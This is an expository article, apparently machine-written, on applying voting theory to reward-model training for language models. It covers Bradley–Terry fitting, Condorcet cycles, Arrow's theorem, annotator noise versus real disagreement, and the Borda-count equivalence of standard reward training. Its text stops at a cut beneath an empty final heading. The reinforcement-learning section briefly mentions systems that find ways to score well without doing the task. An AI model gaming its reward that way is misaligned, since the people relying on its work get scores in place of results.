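# Social Choice Methods for Aligning Language Models with Users Who Disagree

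## Learning from comparisons and the theory of voting

Social choice theory studies how a group, such as an electorate or a committee, can reach one decision when its members want different things. Since about 2023, a growing number of researchers have applied it to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models partly on people's choices between pairs of responses, and people often choose differently. To produce a single model, developers have to combine these conflicting preferences in some way. This makes an old problem of political theory part of *alignment*, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values.

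### From a choice to a trained model

A language model pretrained on a large body of text can continue almost any passage, sound or unsound. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should contain information about the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Further training has to select the behaviour people want, so the developer needs some description of that behaviour.

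In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, using a reward function that the designer supplies to score what it does. Reward functions are hard to write, and systems often find ways to score well without doing the task. Learning from demonstrations avoids this problem but requires people who can do the task well. Comparing two finished attempts is usually easier than writing a reward function or demonstrating the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces learning from such comparisons to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011. The name *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) came about a decade later.

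For a language model, the procedure begins with fine-tuning on examples of good answers, which gives a starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Here $\pi$ denotes a *policy*, the model seen as a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The starting model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a user picks the better one. *Users* here means both the people who make these choices, many of them paid annotators, and the people the finished model serves.

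From many such choices the developer trains a *reward model*, a function $r(x,y)$ that gives each response a single score. The usual link between scores and choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that the chance of choosing $y$ over $y'$ depends only on the difference in their scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training then looks for the scores that minimise the loss

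$$-\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $y^+$ is the chosen response in each comparison and $y^-$ the rejected one. A comparison adds little to the loss when the chosen response already has much the higher score, and a good deal when the scores are the wrong way round. Suppose 100 users compare the same two responses and 70 of them choose $y$. The loss is smallest where $\sigma$ of the score difference equals 0.7, which puts $y$ ahead by $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85 points.

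Last, the developer trains the policy to earn high scores, with a *KL penalty* for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\tau$ sets the price of distance (Rafailov and colleagues write it $\beta$). The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of response on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety. The best policy has a closed form:

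$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

The trained policy depends heavily on $\tau$. If the starting model produces the two responses above equally often, then with $\tau = 1$ the trained policy gives $y$ 70% of the time, matching the split among users. With $\tau = 0.1$ the odds in favour of $y$ become $(7/3)^{10}$, and the response that 30 users in 100 preferred appears about once in 4,800 answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out more generally that policy optimisation can magnify aggregation errors that looked minor in the reward model.

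Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges the closed form to express the reward as $\tau \log(\pi^{*}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in any comparison of two responses. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss in terms of the policy, so the developer can train the policy directly on the choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

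### Rankings, majorities and Arrow's theorem

In voting terms, the responses to a prompt are the alternatives. A *profile* lists every voter's ranking of them, and a *voting rule* turns any profile into a winner or a group ranking. The *majority relation* gives, for each pair of alternatives, the one that more voters prefer. For a large population of users, the corresponding quantity is the *population preference* $P(y \succ y')$, the probability that a randomly drawn user chooses $y$ over $y'$. The *majority margin* is $P(y \succ y') - P(y' \succ y)$. A *Condorcet winner* is an alternative that beats every other one in a majority comparison.

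With only two alternatives, majority voting has little competition. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that copes with every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike and responds in the right direction when someone switches sides, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recounts. The trouble starts with three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) opens with three people and these rankings, best first:

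- Person 1: A, B, C
- Person 2: B, C, A
- Person 3: C, A, B

Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. In this *Condorcet cycle*, each person's preferences are consistent but the majority preferences are circular, so there is no Condorcet winner. A reward model cannot represent this cycle, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. If each pair appears equally often in the data, the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when all three scores are equal, so the reward model predicts an even split on pairs where people divide two to one.

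In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. He set conditions that now usually take this form:

- The rule accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always returns a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one alternative to another, the group's ranking agrees.
- There is no dictator, meaning one person whose strict preferences always become the group's.
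- The group's ranking of two alternatives depends only on how individuals rank those two. This is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

Arrow proved that with more than two alternatives, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second because it can produce cycles. The Borda count, which ranks alternatives by their average win rate against the others, fails the last. A reward model's scores always form a ranking, so reward training avoids cycles but has to break one of the other conditions.

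Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, draw the lesson that a group which wants neither dictators nor vetoes must relax independence. There are many ways to relax it, and they can give different results on the same votes. Their example has 23 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
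| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Each alternative wins under a different well-known rule. The Borda count elects C, narrowly ahead of B. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first-place votes, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The majority relation is again a cycle, and ranked pairs, which drops the weakest majority in a cycle, elects B.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF, along with Amartya Sen's theorem that a rule that accepts all preferences and respects unanimity can guarantee at most one person the final say over matters in their own private sphere. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) call it naive to conclude from such results that direct public input is untenable, because which properties are worth having depends on the decision at hand. According to the Stanford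 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most voting theorists now study the trade-offs between conditions. That seems more useful, since Arrow's theorem rules out only one combination of properties and leaves open how often, and how badly, a given rule goes wrong on the preferences real users have.

### Noise or disagreement

The 70 users in 100 who chose $y$ could come from either of two populations. In one, all users share the same view, and each picks $y$ with probability 0.7 because the difference is slight or their attention wanders. In the other, 70 users would always pick $y$ and 30 would always pick $y'$. The Bradley–Terry loss and the fitted scores are the same in both cases. For the first population, a score estimates a view that all users share, and more data improves the estimate. The second population has no shared view to estimate, so the score amounts to a decision in favour of the 70.

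Voting theory has long treated votes both as evidence about a right answer and as preferences that deserve equal treatment. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that a question has a right answer and that voters judge independently, each with the same probability of being right, above one half. The majority is then more reliable than any single voter. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If voters are worse than chance, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong as the group grows. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2012) examines which familiar voting rules give the best statistical estimate of the truth under some model of voters' errors. Bradley–Terry training is also maximum likelihood estimation, since it chooses the scores that make the observed choices most likely under one particular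 model of error. May's argument for majority rule relies on equal treatment and does not assume a right answer.

Standard training practice treats disagreement between annotators as noise. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), this assumes that each person has a preference about the response, that the labelling task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal where people differ. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) works within these assumptions and estimates noise in public preference datasets at anything from a small fraction to nearly 50%. The top of that range should raise doubts about calling the disagreement noise, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information and look just like the labels an evenly divided population would produce. The same paper notes that complex or ambiguous prompts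 draw more disagreement, as one would expect if some of the noise came from people reading the prompt differently.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to separate errors from real disagreement by filtering out logically inconsistent labels and modelling the remaining variation as differences in judgement. These differences are mild, though. For example, one annotator rates a pair of responses "good" and "normal" and another rates them "good" and "bad", but both prefer the same response. Users who want opposite things are a harder case. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites annotation research in which disagreement reflects ambiguous wording, personal interpretation or conflicting values, and majority voting on labels under-represents some demographic groups.

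The choice of reading changes what a developer should do. If a split is noise, more labels will help and a small $\tau$ does little harm, since it concentrates the policy on the response that everyone would prefer on reflection. If the split is disagreement, more labels only measure it more precisely, and a small $\tau$ removes the minority's preferred response from the model's output. Neither reading can be right for every prompt. Dai and Fleisig contrast the best way to explain a mathematics problem with the best way to discuss a conspiracy theory, and it would be odd to treat split votes on these two questions the same way. Some labels fit neither reading, because the annotator had no preference before being asked.

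### How training differs from an election

The position paper by Conitzer and colleagues, which grew out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley, argues that developers already face questions of social choice when they decide whose judgements to collect, in what form, and how to combine them. Conitzer and colleagues expect that making these decisions deliberately would make the system fairer, because it would take account of more people, make its feedback on factual questions more accurate, and lead more people to accept it. The paper reports no trial of these claims. The claims about fairness and accuracy also rest on different readings of disagreement. The jury theorem supports the claim about accuracy, but it applies only to questions that have a correct answer, and fairness matters most for questions that don't.

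The simplest proposal from Conitzer and colleagues adds one step to RLHF. Several people rank the responses to each prompt, the developer combines the rankings using an openly chosen voting rule, and the reward model learns from the result. Another version trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, simulates a representative sample of the population, and combines the predicted ratings. The most radical version skips fine-tuning and holds a simulated vote over many candidate responses for each prompt. Outsiders could inspect the rule and object to it in all three versions, but how well the simulated versions represent the population depends on how accurate the predictions are. Conitzer and colleagues also consider separate models for separate groups, but worry that this could divide people needlessly or bring the models into conflict.

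Dai and Fleisig explain why voting theory cannot be applied to RLHF unchanged. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and theory commonly assumes that every voter ranks them all. In RLHF, an alternative is a prompt together with a response, so the number of alternatives is unlimited. Each evaluator compares only a handful, few evaluators see any given one, and the evaluators may not resemble the wider public. An election also only needs to produce a winner, whereas a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward model must generalise to new responses, to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a broader population of users. They add that the policy is what matters in the end, and it may lack good properties even if the reward model has them.

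Dai and Fleisig accordingly split the task into extending known preferences to new outputs and deciding how to combine preferences that conflict. They observe that research on RLHF has dealt almost exclusively with the first. They then restate several voting properties for reward models. Their version of unanimity, for instance, requires that if every member of the population values one response above another by more than some margin, the scores differ by more than that margin too. Their version of Condorcet consistency is less convincing. It replaces the count of voters with the average difference in their rewards, which can give a different result. If two users prefer $a$ to $a'$ by one point each and a third prefers $a'$ by five, the majority favours $a$ but the average favours $a'$, and a reward model that meets their condition must follow the average.

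### Two games under one name

The phrase "game-theoretic alignment" covers two uses of game theory in this field, which differ in who the players are. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides methods for diverse preferences into those for "general" preferences and those for "heterogeneous" preferences, and each group uses a different game.

Under general preferences, the game is between two policies that each respond to the same prompt. The first policy's payoff is the probability that users prefer its response, often with KL penalties on both policies. Users' preferences determine the payoffs, but users are not players. At a Nash equilibrium, neither policy can gain by changing on its own. Without the penalties, an equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy. Nash learning from human feedback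 (NLHF) trains towards such an equilibrium. It compares responses in pairs and does not need a single score for each response, so it can handle Condorcet cycles. Cai and colleagues contrast NLHF with a method that trains one policy to beat a fixed opponent, which does not guarantee that the policy will do well against a stronger opponent.

In the second game, which the survey places under heterogeneous preferences, the players are the users, individually or as groups. A user's move is the preference they report, and their payoff is how well the finished model suits them. A user who expects to be outvoted may gain by exaggerating, so the developer has to find a rule under which honest reporting is in everyone's interest. The category also includes methods that don't involve a game. These combine every group's utility into one number to maximise, using a formula called a *welfare function*,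 and their behaviour depends strongly on which function the developer picks.

The survey's labels can mislead. Cai and colleagues describe general preferences as broadly shared human judgements, but $P(y \succ y')$ is an average over users, and the three-person cycle shows how much the users behind such an average can disagree. The heterogeneous methods, by contrast, keep track of who holds which preference. A guarantee from one game also does not carry over to the other. A policy at equilibrium does not lose to any rival on the preferences that users reported, but if some users exaggerated, the guarantee applies to the wrong preferences.

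## Three kinds of variation called heterogeneity

The word "heterogeneity" causes a similar confusion. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists "model heterogeneity" among the training problems that game theory can address. A later entry in the survey, "Heterogeneity in Human Preferences", is about annotators who want different things. "Model heterogeneity" could mean that companies' models differ from each other, or that one model behaves differently each time it runs. It may even be a mistake for variation among people, since the survey's introduction describes the same section as dealing with heterogeneity in human preferences.

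Three kinds of variation matter for the methods in this field:

| Term | Whose behaviour varies | Over what | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between-user heterogeneity | Different users' | From one user to the next, on the same comparison | Ask many users, and ask at least some of them again to subtract their random variation |
| Within-user noise | One user's | From one occasion to the next | Ask the same user the same question again |
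| Within-model variance | One fixed model's | From one run of a task to the next | Run the model repeatedly with the same prompt and settings |

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) distinguishes heterogeneity in the human population from heterogeneity "inside a fixed model's repeated choices", and studies the second. Either can occur without the other, since a model trained on one person's choices may still vary from run to run, and a model trained on a divided public may give the majority's answer every time. Collecting preferences from more people would not make an inconsistent model more consistent.

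Differences between users and noise within a user are harder to tell apart, because both appear in the data as conflicting labels. Survey researchers have long faced this problem. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who watches three hours of television a day but reports two hours once and four another time. Someone else may watch none. Both people's reports vary, but only the gap between three hours and none is a difference in what the survey is meant to measure.

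### Splitting the variance of a yes/no label

Suppose user $i$ chooses response A over response B with probability $p_i$, and let $p$ be the average of $p_i$ over all users. Then $p$ is the population preference $P(A \succ B)$. If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as 0, the answer of a randomly drawn user has variance $p(1-p)$, which splits into two parts:

$$p(1-p)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}_{\text{within-user noise}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{between-user heterogeneity}}.$$

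To check this, note that the noise term equals $p-\mathbb{E}[p_i^2]$ and that the variance of $p_i$ equals $\mathbb{E}[p_i^2]-p^2$. Their sum is $p-p^2$.

Two populations can each choose A half the time for different reasons. In an undecided population, every user chooses A with probability $p_i = 1/2$, so the noise term is 1/4 and the heterogeneity term is zero. In a divided population, half the users always choose A and half always choose B, so the noise term is zero and the heterogeneity term is 1/4. If each user answers once, both populations produce an even split, and adding more users won't distinguish them. Asking the same users again will, because a person's two answers agree half the time in the undecided population and always agree in the divided one.

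The same test works for populations in between. A user's two answers agree with probability $p_i^2+(1-p_i)^2$, so the average rate at which users change their answers is twice the noise term. Two different users disagree at a rate of $2p(1-p)$. The share of the variance that comes from differences between users is therefore

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{p(1-p)} = 1-\frac{\text{rate at which one user's answers change}}{\text{rate at which two users disagree}}.$$

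If half the users choose option A 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time, two users picked at random disagree 50% of the time, and the same user asked twice gives different answers 32% of the time. Differences between users account for 36% of the variance in answers. This calculation assumes that people neither remember their first answer nor change their minds before the second. Users who remember their first answer look more consistent than they are, while a real change of mind looks like noise.

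The heterogeneity term can be positive even when no users want opposite things. Suppose 40 users in 100 always choose A, and the other 60 have no preference and flip a coin. A then receives 70% of the choices, the same split as in the two populations of 100 users discussed earlier, although nobody prefers B. The variance of 0.21 splits into 0.15 of noise and 0.06 of heterogeneity, and the heterogeneity comes entirely from the difference between users who prefer A and users who have no preference. Two answers per user are enough to estimate the variance of $p_i$, but not to tell whether $p_i$ is below 1/2 for some users.

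Even a stable difference between annotators may have little to do with preferences. Chew and colleagues describe two annotators who judge the claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures. One marks it true both times, and the other, who lacks the medical knowledge, marks it false both times. Chew and colleagues treat such a difference as error on a factual question, but on subjective tasks they allow each annotator a true answer of their own. The developer has to choose between these treatments, because the repeat test only measures whether each annotator's answers are consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* raises a related problem with the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both could answer consistently even though they interpret the question differently, and the remedy would be clearer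 instructions.

### How often users repeat their choices

Few preference datasets include repeat judgments by the same person. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected a small number of them in a study where participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, only one answer drew on stored personal information. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of these pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

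An agreement rate of 68% would be expected if people pick the answer they favour 80% of the time. With only ten people, the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The researchers also selected pairs that differed substantially, so ordinary pairs may well produce more noise.

The PRISM dataset contains some accidental repetitions. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and asked them about their background and values. Each participant then held six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models responded to each opening message. Participants rated these responses on a slider, which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying the number.

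Some participants rated the same exchange more than once. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found one who gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to an exchange in which the user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help. The paper examined 44 cases in which a participant's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. It classed 25 as *non-attitudes*, answers from people with no preference to report, and 14 as preferences that people constructed on the spot. In one of those 14 cases, a participant scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

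These 44 cases show what noise can look like, but not how common it is, because they were selected for their inconsistency. In a wider set of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges, 20% of the pairs had scores that differed by at least 15 points. Some of that variation may come from the slider, which Kirk and colleagues acknowledge adds noise because it takes more thought than a simple choice.

Noise may not cancel out across users. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* also analysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The paper concludes that noise biases the results towards permissiveness. But part of the pattern could be a ceiling effect. Anyone who rates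 nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for consistency would favour strict annotators even if lenient ones were just as careful.

### Different contexts and forced choices

Users can also appear to disagree because they are in different situations. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a person's choice but is not available to the reward model. Its example is a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. The developer asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Most of the users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which seriously harms the students who need it.

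The students in this example need not disagree. They may all want advice that fits their finances, and asking about family income would remove the conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues write a user's utility as $u(a,z)$, where $a$ is the response and $z$ the hidden context. The same notation covers users with different values, random errors and datasets that combine different instructions, such as one set of comparisons for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. That generality is useful for proving theorems, but it groups together problems that have different remedies. How a context's effect appears in the data also depends on how long the context lasts. Family income will probably be the same when the developer asks again, so its effect looks like between-user heterogeneity. If preferences depend on the day of the week, the effect can look like noise.

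People can also appear to disagree when they must choose one response but find several acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence. A person may accept both 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaya formed Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. The study's final sample had 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three model-written responses as acceptable or not. Participants accepted more than one response in 225 of the 321 sets of judgements (70%).

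The study's main result is that in 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three participants. Choosing a single winner would discard the others. But this is weak evidence of consensus, because participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two such responses. Participants' written reasons suggest they were not answering at random. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three accepted practical advice, and two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations. Still, the counts show only that individuals often accept several responses, and are little evidence of whether they accept the same ones.

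If someone who finds both responses acceptable has to choose one, the result depends on how they break the tie. Choosing at random adds noise, while a habit of picking the longer response looks like a stable preference. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) models this step separately from lapses of attention and from real differences in how people interpret a task. Tie-breaking can change which response wins. Suppose 40 users accept only A, 20 accept only B and 40 accept both. If those who accept both split evenly, A wins by 60 to 40. If they all pick B, B wins by 60 to 40, although nobody's view of what is acceptable has changed.

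Guerdan and colleagues compare forced choice with a format in which people mark every option they consider reasonable. The second format would show the overlap in the example. Its drawback for preference learning is that it does not record when someone finds two responses acceptable but much prefers one of them.

### Evidence that users differ

PRISM gives some evidence that users really do want different things. Most survey participants agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. Ratings of the importance of value alignment averaged 54 and varied widely. Preferences between models also varied by region. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than in the overall ranking of 21 models, and LLaMA 7B ranked seven places lower among those in Asia.

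The rankings are less clear evidence than the survey answers, because people in different places also asked about different things. Kirk and colleagues therefore looked at groups of participants who had asked the same question, such as seven religious and seven irreligious people who had asked whether God exists. They found that preferences still differed within these groups. But Jha (2026) points out in *Whose Gold?* that PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people ever judge the same response.

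Kirk and colleagues also estimated how often people would choose the most popular model over three others picked at random. The estimate for the US sample was 45%, compared with 25% by chance. They infer that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone. That may be true, but a figure below half would also result if people agreed about the models but judged individual responses inconsistently.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied datasets in which several people judged the same pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The paper counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless everyone had at most a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs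 and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator on each side had a significant preference.

To find out why, the researchers read samples of diverging pairs and listed ten causes, more than one of which could apply to a pair. Length was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to a user who asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Unclear prompts accounted for about a fifth of cases in each dataset, and errors in the responses for 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers attributed more than 75% of disagreements to matters such as style, complexity and unclear prompts, and concluded that most disagreement reflects individual taste.

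Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly on diverging pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label rather than only the majority's. The explanation that annotators diverge because their tastes differ is less certain, since it depends on how researchers interpreted the pairs afterwards. When one response is much longer, annotators could disagree because they have firm views about length or because they hardly care and choose at random.

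Jha examined MultiPref again, in which two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each pair. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of pairs, counting a tie as a label. There were 2,885 pairs on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other. On 9.2% of these, the two groups chose opposite winners.

Noise alone could produce this apparently stable difference between groups. If all four annotators were interchangeable and each picked the better response a little over 80% of the time, the two groups would reverse each other about as often. Comparing the figure with the rate for randomly formed pairs of annotators would show how much expertise adds. To separate noise from heterogeneity, one could compare the experts' 50% disagreement with the 32% of choices that changed in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. The formula would then attribute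 about a third of the variation to differences between users. This is only an illustration, because the tasks and the people were different, but repeating a few hundred questions in MultiPref would have allowed a proper estimate.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, tested directly for differences in values. It surveyed nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totaling 15,000 people. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. The researchers had prepared three of the four, one balanced and two at opposite ends of a value dimension, such as traditional versus secular. In every country, most people's average choices lay near the middle, but substantial numbers leaned clearly in each direction.

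Averaging over several prompts removes only some of the noise. Each participant saw about seven prompts on each of the two main dimensions, so even someone who chose at random would often land some way from the middle. Testing whether each participant's choices on half of the prompts predict their choices on the other half would show how much of the spread is stable.

*Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer dataset that records what people do rather than what they judge to be better. It contains 44,226 choices by 8,167 users of interactive stories, who decided what should happen next. That is only about five choices per user, and users' taste in plots may not predict which answers they want from a chatbot.

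Some disagreement is missing from the data because users can only choose among the responses they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues gave 21 language models the prompts from their survey and found that the English responses clustered around secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of the American participants. In 60–80% of cases, a model's four responses included none that expressed traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first. Asking a model to write four responses at once, with diverse values, raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%. The researchers used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, which shows how opinion divides on a single item much better than the two to five annotators of earlier datasets.

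## The voting rule inside standard reward training

With unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, Bradley–Terry training ranks the responses to a prompt in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. Developers who train reward models in the standard way therefore adopt this rule, usually without intending to.

### The theorem and its proof

Fix a prompt, and suppose that the two responses in each comparison are independent draws from the same distribution $D$. Suppose also that the developer knows the population preference $P(y \succ z)$ for every pair. The Borda score of a response is its average win rate,

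$$B(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\big],$$

where a response compared with itself counts as a tie. The Bradley–Terry loss is

$$L(r)=-\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\log\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big].$$

The theorem states that if the scores $r$ minimise this loss, then $r(y)>r(y')$ exactly when $B(y)>B(y')$.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Change the score of one response $y$ and leave the others alone. This response appears in the loss both as a winner and as a loser, and the two contributions to the derivative combine into

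$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)}=D(y)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))-P(y\succ z)\big].$$

At a minimum the derivative is zero, so

$$B(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big].$$

The left side is the response's actual win rate, and the right side is the win rate that the scores predict. Training makes these averages equal for every response, even if the predictions for particular pairs are wrong. The right side equals $f(r(y))$, where $f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}[\sigma(t-r(z))]$. The function $f$ is the same for every response, and it is strictly increasing because the logistic function $\sigma$ is. A response with a higher reward score therefore has a higher Borda score, which completes the proof.

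The argument requires the loss to reach its minimum at finite scores. If one response wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as that response's score rises, so it has no such minimum. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this by adding a small penalty on squared scores. The penalty adds another increasing term to $f$, so the conclusion still holds.

The equation between actual and predicted win rates long predates language models. Halpern and colleagues trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. All of them assumed that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the scores, the majority relation and the Borda count give the same order. The result becomes interesting when that assumption fails. Lowell Anderson and colleagues came closest to the modern theorem in 2009,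 when they compared Borda voting with Zermelo's method. Siththaranjan and colleagues later applied it to language models, treating the user's identity as one kind of hidden context.

### An example with five people

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows how the Borda count can overrule a majority. Five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, from best to worst, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Across all pairs and all five people, red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red gets the highest reward although three of the five put blue first. Blue is also the Condorcet winner, since it beats both red and green by three votes to two.

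Solving the equations above for this example gives red a lead of about 0.31 points over blue, and blue a lead of about 1.24 over green. The fitted scores then predict these shares:

| Comparison | People who prefer the first colour | Share predicted by the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Red against green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue against red | 60% | 42% |
| Blue against green | 60% | 78% |

The predictions match each colour's average win rate (70% for red, 60% for blue and 20% for green), but they are wrong on every pair and give the wrong winner for blue against red. More data would not help, because the table already assumes that the developer knows everyone's preferences.

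Adding green changes the winner, even though nobody ranks it first. Between red and blue alone, blue wins by three to two. Adding green changes nobody's preference between those two, but red beats green five times and blue beats it only three times, so red wins the Borda count. We would expect this failure of independence from Arrow's theorem.

The result also depends on how often green appears among the sampled responses. If red and blue are equally common, red wins only when green makes up more than a fifth of the sample. Responses usually come from the starting model, so how often that model produces each response helps determine which one counts as the most popular. Near-duplicates of a response can shift the result in the same way.

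### Broad acceptability or blandness

One argument for red is that nobody ranks it last, while two people in five rank blue last. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a response's Borda score is the average, over users, of the share of responses that each user ranks below it. A user who feels strongly about a response therefore has no more influence on its score than a user who ranks it in the same position but cares less. In the college-admissions example, this works against the students who badly need information about grants. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and the Borda count limits how much those people can achieve.

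Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise to which no subgroup strongly objects, but this is only a tendency. Suppose 80 users rank three responses X, Y, Z and another 20 rank them Y, Z, X. X wins 80% of its comparisons and Y wins 60%, so X gets the highest reward even though a fifth of users rank it last.

The classic objection is that a rule of this kind favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) applies the objection to chatbots and argues that the training loss, as well as deliberate safety tuning, can make models feel like "the safe average".

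A synthetic experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows the mechanism. The alternatives were numbers $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's utility was $a$. From 0.8 upwards, it was either $2a$ or zero, each with probability one half, depending on a hidden variable. Expected utility is therefore highest at 1. But an alternative just below 0.8 wins about 90% of its comparisons, while the alternative at 1 wins only 55%. The learned scores closely followed the win rates, so the reward model scored the reliable alternative higher than the divisive one. It is unknown how much of the blandness in real chatbots comes from this effect, partly because the next stage of training also narrows what a model writes.

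### From a small lead to near-certainty

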